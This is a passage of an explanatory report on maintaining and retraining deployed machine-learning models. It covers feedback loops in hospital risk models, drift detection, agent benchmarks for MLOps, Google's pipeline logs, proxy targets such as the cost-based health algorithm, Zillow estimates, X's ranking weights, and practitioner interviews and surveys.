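In all these replays, the records stay the same whatever the model predicts. A model in real use can change the outcomes, as the theory of performative prediction describes. Researchers have simulated what happens when a hospital retrains a model on outcomes that the model has changed.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, used records of 130,000 admissions to intensive care at hospitals in New York and Boston. In their simulations, a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors sometimes act on the warning, and the treatment sometimes works. When it does, the records show a patient who had the danger signs but survived, and a model retrained on enough of these records learns to underestimate the risk.

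In a study by Vaid and colleagues, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly cleared, after one retraining. They kept its sensitivity at 90% throughout, so the decline in performance appeared as more false alarms. For example, if a model with a specificity of 80% loses a quarter of it, the model clears only 60% of survivors, and false alarms double from 200 to 400 for every 1,000 survivors.

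A model can also spoil another model's data. A new model for predicting deaths had 8% to 15% lower specificity when doctors had already been using a model that predicted kidney injury. When both models were in use at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Engineers responsible for a model may therefore need to know about every other model that influences the same patients.

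ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the models trained on altered data performed worse than the original model in every scenario. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in all their simulations, and suggest that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model's predictions. The size of the harm depends on how often doctors follow the model and how well their treatments work, which hospitals rarely know in advance. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in general terms. If people already act on a risk score, a new score trained on the results will be miscalibrated.

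In Vaid and colleagues' simulations, correct warnings distort the data used to train the next model because they prevent the deaths they predict. Wrong warnings can also do harm, by causing the outcome they predict. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that wrongly predicts that a patient is dying. Doctors move the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the prediction appears correct in the record.

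If 900 of 1,000 patients would survive with normal treatment, a model that wrongly flags 20% of those 900 raises 180 false alarms. If every false alarm leads to a death, the model causes 180 deaths, in addition to any deaths among the other 100 patients. The model's true specificity is 80%, but it appears to be 100% in the records because every patient it wrongly flagged has died. A detector that compares predictions with outcomes therefore does not detect these errors, and retraining on the records leads the next model to repeat them with more confidence.

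Adam and colleagues simulated this worst case on intensive-care records, starting with data from 1996 to 1998 and updating the model every year until 2019. The model got worse over time even when its performance on the recorded labels seemed stable or improving. The usual trial before release cannot reveal the problem, because doctors do not see the model's predictions and so cannot act on them.

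The decision threshold had a large effect. The threshold with the best initial F1 wrongly flagged 19% of survivors. Another had a slightly lower initial F1 but wrongly flagged only 9%, and after a few years the model that used it was better on average. Optimising a model for its first year can therefore make its later versions worse. Adam and colleagues recommend simulating several rounds of updates before choosing a threshold.

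Large neural networks deteriorated faster than simple models when the initial false-alarm rate was high, because they could fit the false labels more closely. Frequent updates did extra harm when the model trained only on recent data, but not when it also kept records from before its release. This complicates the earlier advice to drop old data when conditions change, since the oldest records may be the only ones the model has not influenced.

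Software was poor at finding the false labels. On a small set of credit records, none of three methods found them more reliably than chance. On the intensive-care records, the crude remedy of retraining without any patients the model had flagged worked best. Experts can sometimes correct the labels, but here nobody can observe whether a patient who died in palliative care would have lived with other treatment. Adam and colleagues suggest measuring how much the model influences doctors by asking for their opinions on a random sample of patients before and after they see the prediction.

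Feedback can also affect models that learn from internet text and images, some of which older models produced. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports experiments with image and language models in which retraining could make a model more useful while amplifying its biases, so a company that measured only usefulness would have approved those updates.

### A favourable result from Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, offer better evidence for alarms. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to predict who would die in hospital within two weeks. Their detector did not need labels. It compared recent patients with earlier ones over a moving 14-day window by applying maximum mean discrepancy, the test that compares whole records, to the outputs of a model trained on the earlier patients.

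The detector found shifts when one hospital changed how often it ran two laboratory tests, and the model's performance fell for several groups of patients. It found none when two other hospitals upgraded a third test. It also found no shift over the whole COVID-19 pandemic period, but the moving window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

Subasri and colleagues then replayed data from March 2019 to August 2020 and let the alarms trigger updates. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals, whereas Dasari had found the opposite for abrupt and gradual drift. The two experiments differ in many ways. The Toronto model was a neural network, its alarms did not depend on labels, and the pandemic was a real and unusually large disturbance.

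Updating the model in response to the alarms also worked better than leaving it unchanged during the pandemic, with a reported gain in AUC of 0.44. The direction of this result is more credible than its size, which is hard to accept as it stands. Even if the updated model had been perfect, with an AUC of 1, the unchanged one would have scored 0.56, little better than chance, whereas its earlier scores for different groups of illnesses were mostly between 0.75 and 0.87.

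The researchers closely tuned the policy, including how much recent data each update used and how strong the evidence of a shift had to be. They warn that another hospital would have to find its own settings. Longer training made the model forget what it had learned from earlier patients.

No doctor in the Toronto replay acted on the model's predictions, so the experiment cannot show whether the policy would still work under the feedback that Vaid and colleagues simulated. Subasri and colleagues list feedback loops among the risks and call for tests in live use. An update that helps in a replay could do harm in a hospital once staff start to rely on the model, and the alarm that triggered the update would work the same way in both cases.

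In every medical experiment, the researchers also decided what to predict. If a Toronto hospital wanted to find the patients whom treatment would help most, instead of those most likely to die, that change of goal would not itself trigger the drift detector.

### Agents that diagnose and repair models

A retraining policy chooses from a short list of actions, and the choice depends little on why performance fell. In *Self-Healing Machine Learning*, Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2024) proposed an early alternative in which software looks for the cause first. In their example, a faulty sensor makes 80% of the labels in one batch meaningless. Retraining on that batch after an alarm would leave the model worse than before, and removing the bad data would be a better repair.

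The system proposed by Rauba and colleagues works in four stages. It estimates whether the model has deteriorated, assigns probabilities to possible causes, proposes repairs that suit those causes, and tests the repairs on new data. In their example of a model that predicts diabetes, the system assigns a 95% probability to faulty data, 3% to concept drift and 2% to overfitting, where the model has learned accidental details of its training examples. It then tests two repairs. One removes impossible values, such as ages over 200, and the other lets the model use combinations of inputs. The system adopts the first because it gives the lower loss. Rauba and colleagues also built a version in which language models suggest the causes and the repairs.

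They measure the certainty of a diagnosis by its entropy,

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is the probability of each cause. Entropy is zero if the system is sure of one cause, and highest if it considers all of them equally likely. For the diabetes model it is 0.23, compared with 1.10 if each cause had a probability of one third. A low figure shows that the system is confident, but a confident diagnosis can still be wrong, which is why the test at the end matters.

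That test uses a loss function that people supply. The system looks for the repair that minimises

average loss of the repaired model on current data

and has no step for revising the loss. The system can take background information into account, so at the subscription company it might read the budget and propose a higher decision threshold. But the final stage would reject that repair if it still used the old costs, just as an automatic approval test would.

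By 2026 researchers were testing agents on a much wider range of maintenance work. Earlier benchmarks had often used tasks from data-science competitions, where the organisers supply the data and the score. *MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) instead contains 212 tasks built from the code of 31 real machine-learning projects. The tasks include checking incoming data, keeping inputs consistent between training and use, setting up monitoring, and adding checks that a model must pass before release. An agent edits the code, and hidden tests check that the new function works and that the old ones still do.

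Tran and colleagues set aside 25 tasks for developing the benchmark and evaluated six agents on the other 187. The best agent solved 31.2% of the tasks but passed 68.7% of the individual tests, so many of its solutions were partly right. To make sure the tests would catch plausible mistakes, Tran and colleagues wrote a faulty solution for each task. Some of these added a release check that could never fail, or reported monitoring figures without a threshold for raising an alarm. Partly right solutions can be dangerous in this kind of work because a manager who saw such a check might believe the model was under control.

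Every task in the benchmark gives the agent a stated objective, with the business reason for the change, the behaviour the new code must have, and the limits it must respect. The agent has to work out how to meet the requirement, but not whether the company still wants it. People also set the goals for the agents at Meta and YouTube, although the YouTube agents could look for better proxies.

A harder benchmark could leave out the requirement. It might give an agent the company's budget, some emails between managers and a churn model with outdated costs, and test whether the agent notices that the costs need to change. This would cover the common case in which the company has made a decision but nobody has told the engineers. However, the benchmark's developers could score the answers only if they knew which costs were right, and they could know that only if the company had already decided.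 The benchmark therefore could not test what an agent should do when the managers still disagree.

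## Measurements of models in use

Researchers fix the goal of a replay or benchmark before they start. Records from deployed systems can show what companies do with retrained models and whether a higher score brings the result the companies wanted. Sometimes these records also show that the model had the wrong target from the start.

### Many retrainings, few releases

*Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) analysed the logs of 3,000 pipelines at Google over about four months. The pipelines belonged to hundreds of teams in areas such as advertising, video recommendations and maps, and trained more than 450,000 models. On average, a pipeline updated its models seven times a day, but a few very busy pipelines account for much of that figure. Most pipelines trained about one model a day, while 1.12% made more than 100 updates a day.

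Most of these models never went into service. Xin and colleagues give the share released as one in four in their introduction and about one in five in their detailed results. The first figure matches their average of three unreleased models between releases. The second counts all models together, which probably gives busy pipelines more weight. The sample excluded pipelines that had released no models, so the share across all of Google's pipelines would have been lower.

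A model can go unreleased without being a failure. Many pipelines trained several models on the same data to compare them, and some used one model as the starting point for the next. Other pipelines produced models that failed a check or did no better than the one in use. About half of the pipelines included steps that checked the data and the new model and blocked the release if there was a problem.

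Xin and colleagues tested whether drift explained why some models were not released. If it did, the data for unreleased models should have been less similar to the previous model's data than the data for released models was. The average similarity was 0.099 for unreleased models and 0.109 for released ones, so input drift explains very little. However, the researchers had only summary statistics for each input, so they could not detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. Changes to the training code did not explain why models were not released either.

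The logs do not record whether software or a person started each retraining, so they cannot show how much of the retraining was automatic. About 15% of models used different training code from the previous model, which is limited evidence of people's decisions. Some of those edits could have changed the objective, but the logs do not record why anyone made them.

Xin and colleagues also built a model to predict whether a pipeline would release its next model, before that model was trained. By skipping the unpromising runs, Google could have avoided half the computing used on unreleased models without losing a release. But the predictor learned from what teams had released in the past, so if a team changed its objective, the predictor might skip the first models that met the new one.

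These figures are from before AI agents took over some of this work. In 2026, the agent that Li and colleagues ran at Meta kept about 30% of its experiments. These experiments were deliberate changes to a single model, so the share is not directly comparable with Google's.

### Better scores and business results

A pipeline usually releases a model because it scores better on stored records. *150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2019) compared gains in these offline scores with gains in a business measure during randomised trials at the travel site Booking.com. The comparison covered 46 models, in pairs of an old and a new version. The correlation was −0.1 (90% confidence interval −0.45 to 0.27). Even a correlation of 0.27 would mean that offline gains explained only about 7% of the variation in business gains.

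The old versions had already succeeded in earlier trials, which may have left little room for improvement and so weakened the correlation. Bernardi and colleagues offer other explanations. The old and new models may agree about most customers, so few people see any difference. Customers may find very accurate predictions unsettling. Or the new model may be better at a proxy, such as getting clicks, without being better at selling rooms.

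Booking.com ran a trial of each new model, as Meta's engineers later did with their final model. Teams whose retraining policy is to release any model with a higher offline score skip this trial.

### A model that predicted cost

A live test works only if someone has chosen the right result to measure. Hospitals and insurers in the United States have used a commercial algorithm to find patients who need extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied its scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for a care programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider the programme for those above the 55th.

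The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. It worked well by that standard, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But the researchers also had the patients' diagnoses and test results, so they could compare the scores with health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

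The algorithm learned to give lower scores to people on whom the health system spent less. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care, so they received lower scores even though race was not an input. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify automatically, the Black share of those who qualified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

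A detector that tracked errors in predicted cost would not have detected the problem. Checking errors separately by race would not have helped much, since the cost predictions were about right for both groups. Retraining on newer records would have reproduced the same pattern, because the lower spending was in the labels themselves. Nothing had drifted, and the problem became visible only when someone compared the scores with a different outcome.

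Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same patients, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on records of 3.7 million insured patients. Under the original score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

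These tests used past records, so they show who would have qualified for help under each target but not whether those patients would have become healthier. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, and it may undercount illness in people who go undiagnosed because they rarely see a doctor. A hospital that adopted the new target would still need someone to check whether it was the right one.

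### House prices that follow the estimate

The property website Zillow has a different problem, because its estimates affect the prices that it later uses to make and judge them. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Interactions*, recorded the site's published estimates, called Zestimates, about every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. They analysed 39,407 homes that went on sale in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. (Their study does not cover Zillow's home-buying business, which failed later in 2021.)

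A high estimate and a high asking price might both reflect something the researchers could not see, such as a good view, even if the seller did not follow Zillow. Fu and colleagues therefore looked for changes in the estimate that occurred when the seller had no other reason to change the price. Zillow bases its estimates partly on comparable homes, some of which are in other neighbourhoods and rarely shown on the seller's page. When those homes' estimates rise, the seller's own estimate rises too, although she has probably never looked at those homes.

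Using this variation, the researchers found that a 1% higher estimate raised the asking price by 0.66%. The effect ranged from 0.55% in Pittsburgh to 0.88% in Austin, where sale prices need not be public and sellers have less information from other sources. The method would overstate the effect if distant homes also reflected a wider change in demand. To limit this, the researchers compared homes within the same neighbourhood and month.

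Once a home is listed, the estimate moves towards the asking price. In Pittsburgh, it averaged $224,000 before listing and $249,000 afterwards, when asking prices averaged $252,000. Buyers also seem to take the estimate into account. Among homes with the same asking price, a 1% higher updated estimate was associated with a 0.26% higher sale price.

Zillow's errors are harder to measure when its estimates influence asking prices. Suppose a seller would have asked $300,000, but Zillow's estimate is 10% too high, at $330,000. If the estimate has its average effect on her asking price, she asks about $320,000. Compared with that price, the estimate looks only 3% too high. If the home sells for $320,000, a model retrained on the sale will learn part of the original error as if it were evidence about the market.

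The error can shrink with each round. In the simplest version of the loop, each new estimate copies the latest asking price and the next seller responds in the same way. A 10% error then falls to 6.6%, 4.4% and 2.9%. The newspaper's predictions also settled when feedback was weak. With Austin's figure of 0.88, an error of 6.8% would remain after three rounds.

Fu and colleagues checked whether this happened after the United States declared a COVID-19 emergency in March 2020. If the loop were strong, the first shock should have put local prices and estimates on lasting new paths, but they found no sign of this. They suggest this is because Zillow hides an estimate when it is too uncertain, and because sellers and buyers rely on estimates less when those for nearby homes have been wrong. The evidence is reassuring, but it comes from one shock in three cities.

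The researchers could see Zillow's published estimates but not how it trained its model, so they could not tell whether an estimate changed because Zillow had retrained the model or because the same model had received a new input, such as the asking price. The estimates changed quickly after a listing, which fits the second explanation.

In March 2022 Zillow reported that its price estimates had a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for homes off it. The first figure is much lower partly because the software can use the asking price, which an earlier estimate may have influenced. For anyone deciding whether to retrain the model, errors on off-market homes are a better test of how well it predicts without an asking price. Even those homes' eventual sale prices, however, may respond to a published estimate.

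### Who sets the weights at X

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its ranking system to show which parts it learns from data and which it sets separately. For each post, a model predicts the probability that a user will like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The system then computes

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

In Twitter's 2023 release, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that the company kept these weights outside the code because it needed to change them often.

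By May 2026 X (2026) had handed nearly everything else to a large neural network. The company wrote that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The weighted sum was still a separate step. In August X expanded the release to include the weights themselves, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The reply weight had fallen to 5.0, as Li and Gao (2026) note in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*

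That change can reorder a feed even if every prediction stays the same. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, but a 5% chance of liking post B and a 2% chance of replying to it.

| Weights | Post A | Post B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (like 0.5, reply 13.5) | 0.235 | 0.295 | B |
| August 2026 (like 0.5, reply 5.0) | 0.150 | 0.125 | A |

Li and Gao describe the predictions as a forecasting task and the weights as the platform's judgment. More data can make the forecast of replies more accurate, but it cannot show whether a reply should count as much as 27 likes or 10.

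According to Twitter's documentation, quoted in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, the company first weighted each kind of action to contribute about equally to the average score, so rare actions got large weights. It then adjusted the weights from time to time to improve "platform metrics". The documentation does not identify those metrics or the people who set the weights. Software may help by searching for weights that raise a metric, in which case the important human decision is the choice of metric.

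A platform may know which metric it wants to improve but still struggle to find the best ranking weights. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) explains that platforms often want the weights that maximize user retention. Experiments can test only a few combinations because each needs many users and a long time. Past data cover more combinations, but users who see different feeds also differ in ways the platform has not recorded, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the weights.

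X kept changing its weights after August. Mick, a user who reads each release with an AI's help, logs the changes in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The weight on a predicted "not interested" response went from −43.2 in August to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and, most recently, −55.72. The first two steps are increases of exactly 10% in magnitude. Such round steps look more like settings tried by a person or a search program than values estimated from data, though the log isn't enough to tell.

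The log also shows that a single weight can be misleading on its own. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the like weight as 0.5 in the August code, and Mick gives it as 0.708 in the latest release. The penalty for a predicted "not interested" response also grew, but by a smaller proportion, so it went from outweighing about 86 likes to outweighing about 79.

Choosing better weights may not be enough if the formula adds up its terms, because many predicted likes can then make up for a lack of predicted replies. Li and Gao compared posts about the 2024 US election that had the same total engagement. Replies made up 33% of the engagement with posts linking to low-credibility sources, against 46% for high-credibility ones. In their simulation, changing the weights barely narrowed the gap in exposure between the two kinds of source and sometimes widened it. Reducing a post's score unless the model predicted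 enough replies and quotes worked better.

Published code also shows only part of the system. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version of X's older repository from the user's feed back to its sources. They found 13 points where running code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. For example, the code multiplied a post's score by 0.75 if the user did not follow the account that posted it, but X could override that figure in its live system. The August 2026 release disclosed many more settings, but outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

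### Comparison groups

A record of weight changes cannot show what effect the changes had. If users reported fewer posts after X raised a penalty in October, the new weight might be the cause, but so might a change in the news. To find out, X would have to show some users the old ranking while others saw the new one. Similarly, Google's logs show that teams left most retrained models unreleased, but not whether those models would have done better or worse in use.

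Twitter once kept a comparison group for its whole ranking system. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes an experiment on about 5% of accounts, in which the control group did not get the ranked feed. The company excluded the control group's data from training but routinely tested its models' predictions on those users, and used the results when deciding whether to release some features. This gave engineers a record of behaviour that the ranking had influenced less, though it still had some effect because control users saw posts whose authors and audiences were using the ranked feed.

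X's 2026 code can withhold a fixed percentage of posts from users for experiments, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the default is zero. The public code does not show whether X's live system uses a different value.

When a deployed model has no comparison group, outsiders who want to measure its effects have to find one. Fu and colleagues used comparable homes that sellers were unlikely to have seen, and their conclusion depends on that assumption. Booking.com could measure a new model's effect without such an assumption because it assigned customers at random. But a randomized trial measures only the outcomes that someone chose. If a hospital had run a trial of two versions of the care algorithm and judged them by how well they predicted cost, it could have picked the better predictor and left the sicker patients waiting.

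## Interviews and surveys of the people who maintain models

Google's logs show when teams retrained their models, but researchers have to ask people to learn how teams chose the moment and why they left most new versions unreleased. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers about how they train, release, monitor and repair models. The researchers found that running a model took constant manual effort, although they had expected it to need less human work than building one.

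The engineers worked on products ranging from chatbots to self-driving cars, at companies of all sizes. Twelve of the 18 were in the western United States, partly because the researchers began with their own professional contacts before they advertised in online communities. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues reported in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), their first paper on the same interviews, that only 22% were women. Every engineer maintained a live model, so the study leaves out companies where nobody does that job. It also leaves out the product managers and executives who often set a model's goals.

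### Schedules chosen for convenience

None of the 18 interviewees described a scientific procedure for deciding how often to retrain. An engineer at a financial technology company said the schedule was "just like, finger to the wind". Intervals ranged from hours to months. For one recommender system, training took three or four hours, so the team started each run as soon as the last one finished. A cybersecurity company retrained every day because the simplest option was to add training to an existing daily job that processed new data. The engineer there pointed out that a model retrained every day has little time to go stale.

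Convenience can be a good enough reason if retraining is cheap. At Katz's figures of $1,000 for an update and $500 a day for a stale model, daily retraining would cost more than it could save. If automation cut the cost of an update to $10, retraining today instead of tomorrow would save money on average if the chance of a shift was above 10 / 500, or 2%. The engineers did not report making such calculations.

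Frequent retraining also needs fresh labels. Six engineers said that labels arrived late, sometimes after unpredictable delays. One in finance waited at least two weeks for feedback and sometimes got none. Another company spent two to three years building a process for labelling live data by hand, and a third hired freelancers to label about 20 examples a day.

Twenty labels a day are enough to detect a collapse in a model's accuracy but not a gradual decline. If the model's true error rate is 10%, the margin of error on one day's sample is about 13 percentage points. After 30 days the company has 600 labels, and the margin is about 2.4 points. That is enough to detect a rise to 15%, but only as an average over the whole month.

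Many of the engineers had inherited their models. One said some models at their company were six or seven years old. A person who takes over such a model can keep it up to date without learning why the company chose its target or whether anyone still wants that target.

### Alerts that engineers ignore

Much of the monitoring the engineers described looks for broken data rather than drift. Their software checks that values fall within set bounds, that columns have the right type and that not too many entries are missing. One engineer gave the example of a dataset that should cover 50 states and suddenly covers only 40. At several companies, the engineers took turns being on call for a week or two, and whoever was on call investigated the alerts.

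Most alerts led to nothing. The engineer who worked on recommender systems estimated that 90% needed no immediate action, and remembered only one time, years earlier, when the team had to get up at night to fix something. Another described colleagues "getting bombed" with alerts. Some teams responded by silencing alerts, which risks missing a real decline. False alarms are hard to avoid when a team tests each of 200 inputs separately, because every test adds another chance of one.

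The engineers could easily compute the statistics but struggled to decide what threshold should trigger an alert. One who worked in cloud computing said that "no one knows how to set" these thresholds, and that companies now employ people to evaluate models continually. When the engineer who chose a threshold leaves, successors cannot tell whether it reflects a real danger or a guess.

One company was training a second model to filter alerts, based on how often engineers had acted on alerts of the same type. This should reduce the number of unimportant alerts, but if tired engineers have been ignoring a type that sometimes matters, the filter will hide it. Engineers then can't correct the filter by acting on those alerts, because they no longer see them. The company could guard against this by showing engineers a random sample of the hidden alerts.

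Experienced engineers preferred to see every alert and do the filtering themselves, because they learned something about the system even from false alarms. New colleagues shadowed them for their first two turns on call, until they knew the patterns.

For *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022) interviewed 13 practitioners in fields such as finance, healthcare and online retail. All 13 said they should monitor changes in the data and in the model's performance, but they lacked a reliable way to tell whether a change was a cause for concern. One had worked on an app that people used mostly at weekends, so a monitor that compared Saturday with Friday would report drift every week.

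Comparing Saturday with earlier Saturdays solves that problem but doesn't help with one-off events. Shergadwala and colleagues suggest that monitoring tools should have adjustable thresholds and record users' preferences, so that people can apply their knowledge of their field. At the subscription company, the marketing team could enter the university campaign in a shared calendar before the students arrived. The engineers would then know what caused the shift in the inputs and could check whether the model handled students well. The head of subscriptions could use the same calendar to record a change in what a subscriber is worth to the company.

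The practitioners wanted monitoring software to inform people's decisions, not to start retraining by itself. One considered it risky to refresh a model without a way to check that the new version worked as intended. They did want software to find the errors that people used to look for and document by hand. Shergadwala and colleagues do not report how many of the 13 practitioners objected to automatic retraining.

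The sample is skewed because the researchers recruited people who either built monitoring tools or needed them, and some spoke on behalf of customers. People who sell monitoring tools have a reason to stress the need for them. The interviewees averaged only 2.7 years of experience in the field, and at least one used drift in a model's predictions as a proxy for its performance, which misses pure concept drift.

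### Repairs outside the model

The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed often handled a fault by writing a rule instead of changing the model. One team's software for recognising names kept missing the president of Egypt, whose name has many spellings. Retraining would have meant relabelling the training data, so the team added a simple check for similar spellings. At another company, engineers found that a customer-service chatbot invented opening hours, and they blocked any suggested reply that contained a time of day.

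Rules like these work immediately and anyone can read them, but they accumulate. The recommender-system engineer said that even after a model had improved, removing its old filters was too risky because nobody could be sure what else depended on them.

A rule can also implement a change of objective. A cloud-computing company used a model to allocate resources among its customers, with fixed rules for the most critical ones. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, it had to reserve resources for hospitals. The model may still have performed its original task as well as before, but some customers now mattered more. Shankar and colleagues do not discuss the case as a change of objective, but it is the clearest example in their paper. The change came from people who knew about the pandemic and decided what the company owed to hospitals.

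A rule that sets the new priority stays in force after the emergency unless somebody has the job of reviewing it. The rule's allocations also enter the logs without any record of the reason, so a future model could learn that hospitals always get what they ask for.

### Criteria that change with each failure

Ten of the 18 engineers worked in teams that kept adding to their test data as they discovered new kinds of failure. At one small company, three people met weekly to review a queue of failed predictions, and analysts then collected similar examples for future tests. An engineer who worked on self-driving cars contrasted this with academic research, where the test data usually stay the same.

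Adding live cases that the model got wrong keeps tests relevant, but it makes scores harder to compare. Suppose the deployed model is right on 90% of 1,000 test cases, and the engineers add 100 of its live mistakes. Its score falls to 900 / 1,100, or 82%, although the model has not changed. An equally accurate candidate that makes different mistakes might get 90 of the added cases right, and would then score 90%. An automatic approval rule would count this as a gain of 8 points. The engineers can check whether the gain is real by also testing both models on a fresh random sample of live cases.

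Each addition also reflects a judgement about which failures matter, and people do not always agree on what counts as a failure. Engineers at three companies said that the people who labelled their data often contradicted one another. One, who managed a team in banking, said that no quantity of labels helps without a "very clear human definition of what they mean". For example, if two labellers disagree about whether the subscriber whose credit card expired should count as having cancelled, more training data will not settle the question. Once somebody decides, the target has changed a little, and the older labels may need correcting before the next retraining.

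### Agreeing on a product metric

Eight of the engineers said their teams agreed on a product metric with business analysts, product managers or customers before a model's first release. Typical metrics were the share of people who click on something and the share who cancel. The manager in banking thought many projects fail because teams show their bosses good precision figures instead of the business results the company uses to judge everyone else.

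The teams used their chosen metric to control releases. Software retrained the models, but engineers reviewed the results and decided when a new version could move from a test group to a larger share of users. At a company that makes a website builder, the product team had to approve every change to a model, and a version went into full use only if it led significantly more people to subscribe. This requirement protects a company from the problem Booking.com measured, where better offline scores did not bring better business results.

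The procedure protects less well against an outdated metric. If the website company began to care more about how long people stay than how many sign up, it would keep approving models that attract subscribers who soon leave. Shankar and colleagues list changing business requirements among the things engineers have to manage during evaluation, but their detailed examples mostly concern failures that engineers can see in the data. The study cannot show how often managers change a goal without telling the engineers, because engineers who don't know about a change can't report it in an interview.

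### How many models anyone monitors

Surveys reach more organisations than interviews, including some where monitoring hardly exists. Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues (2024) collected 188 complete responses from 25 countries between January and April 2022 for *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*. They asked what share of machine-learning projects that reach production have their models monitored. Of the 160 people who answered, 33% said less than a fifth, 21% said between a fifth and two fifths, and 19% said four fifths or more. Taking the midpoint of each range gives an average share of about 42%.

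Teams that did monitor their models mostly watched inputs, outputs and the decisions that followed. 13% reported monitoring fairness. The most common complaints were that teams had to build their own tools and did not know which metrics to choose.

The survey is less informative about automated retraining. Zimelewicz and colleagues asked whether respondents' organisations followed MLOps practices, giving an automated pipeline for retraining and release as an example, and about 29% said yes. This figure does not measure the share of organisations that automate retraining, because a team could retrain automatically but answer no because it did not use the term MLOps, or answer yes because it followed some other MLOps practice.

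The estimate is also less precise than the paper suggests. The paper gives a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, which is impossible with 168 answers. The usual calculation gives about 7 points, for a range of 22% to 36%. Even that range doesn't account for how the researchers recruited participants. They sent the survey to partner companies and posted it on social media, and most responses came from Europe and South America, with the largest group from Brazil.

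Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners, of whom 70% had encountered problems with deployed models. Only 38% of the problems they described concerned the quality of the model's outputs, through drift, bad data or unusual cases, so a drift detector would not help with most of the problems. A quarter concerned slow responses, and others involved overloaded computers, security or fairness.

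Of the 91, 47% monitored their systems with automated tools, 19% did so by hand and 9% relied on complaints and other feedback from users. Another 2% combined these methods, and 23% did not monitor at all. Experience made no visible difference to the choice. Some monitored by hand because they could not find a suitable tool, especially for systems built on language models, whose correct answers vary by field.

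About three quarters of respondents who monitored their models had run into problems, compared with about half of those who did not. This is probably because people who monitor their models notice more problems, and people who have had problems are more likely to start monitoring. The 70% figure may therefore be too low, since some of the remaining respondents may have had problems they never noticed.

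Forty percent of the participants took three days or longer to find and fix a problem. About a third of the sample described the difficulties of monitoring, mainly extra work, false alarms and the effort of setting thresholds. When asked what they wanted from better tools, participants most often chose automatic set-up of monitors (19% of all choices). Recommended fixes received 12%, automatic fixes 10%, and a feature linking business objectives to requirements and metrics 12%. That feature would show which models and alarms needed attention once somebody recorded a change in an objective, but it would not detect the change itself.

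Naveed and colleagues' sample differs a good deal from the earlier one. More than a third of the participants were in Pakistan, 23% in Australia and 20% in the United States. The researchers found most of them through LinkedIn messages and recruited 28 through a website that pays people to take part in studies. Two thirds worked in teams of ten people or fewer. The 77% of participants who monitor in 2025 cannot be compared directly with the 42% of projects monitored in 2022. Zimelewicz and colleagues asked about shares of projects, while someone who monitors one model out of ten could count as monitoring in the later survey.

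### What users of automated tools kept for themselves

Before AI agents could carry out experiments, companies used AutoML, software that automatically tries many kinds of model and settings and picks the best. Doris Xin, who also led the study of Google's logs, and colleagues interviewed 16 users of these tools about which tasks they still did by hand (Xin, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *Whither AutoML?*). They conducted the interviews between October 2019 and March 2020 and found nine of the participants through personal connections.

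The participants spent about half their time preparing data and did roughly 80% of that work manually. Some worked manually because the tools were incomplete, and others because they thought only someone who knew the field could tell which data made sense. They also narrowed the search by hand. A participant who worked on recognising brand logos complained that the tool started every new search from scratch, without using earlier ones.

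Six participants went back to building models by hand when the stakes were high. The participant who worked on logos could inspect everything the tool did but still had no idea why its design worked. Without hands-on experience, this person was unwilling to sign off on the model and deploy it. However, a biomedical researcher found that the tool sometimes chose models she would never have tried, and that they did better than her usual ones.

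Four participants reported turning a business need into an objective for a model, and all four did it by hand.

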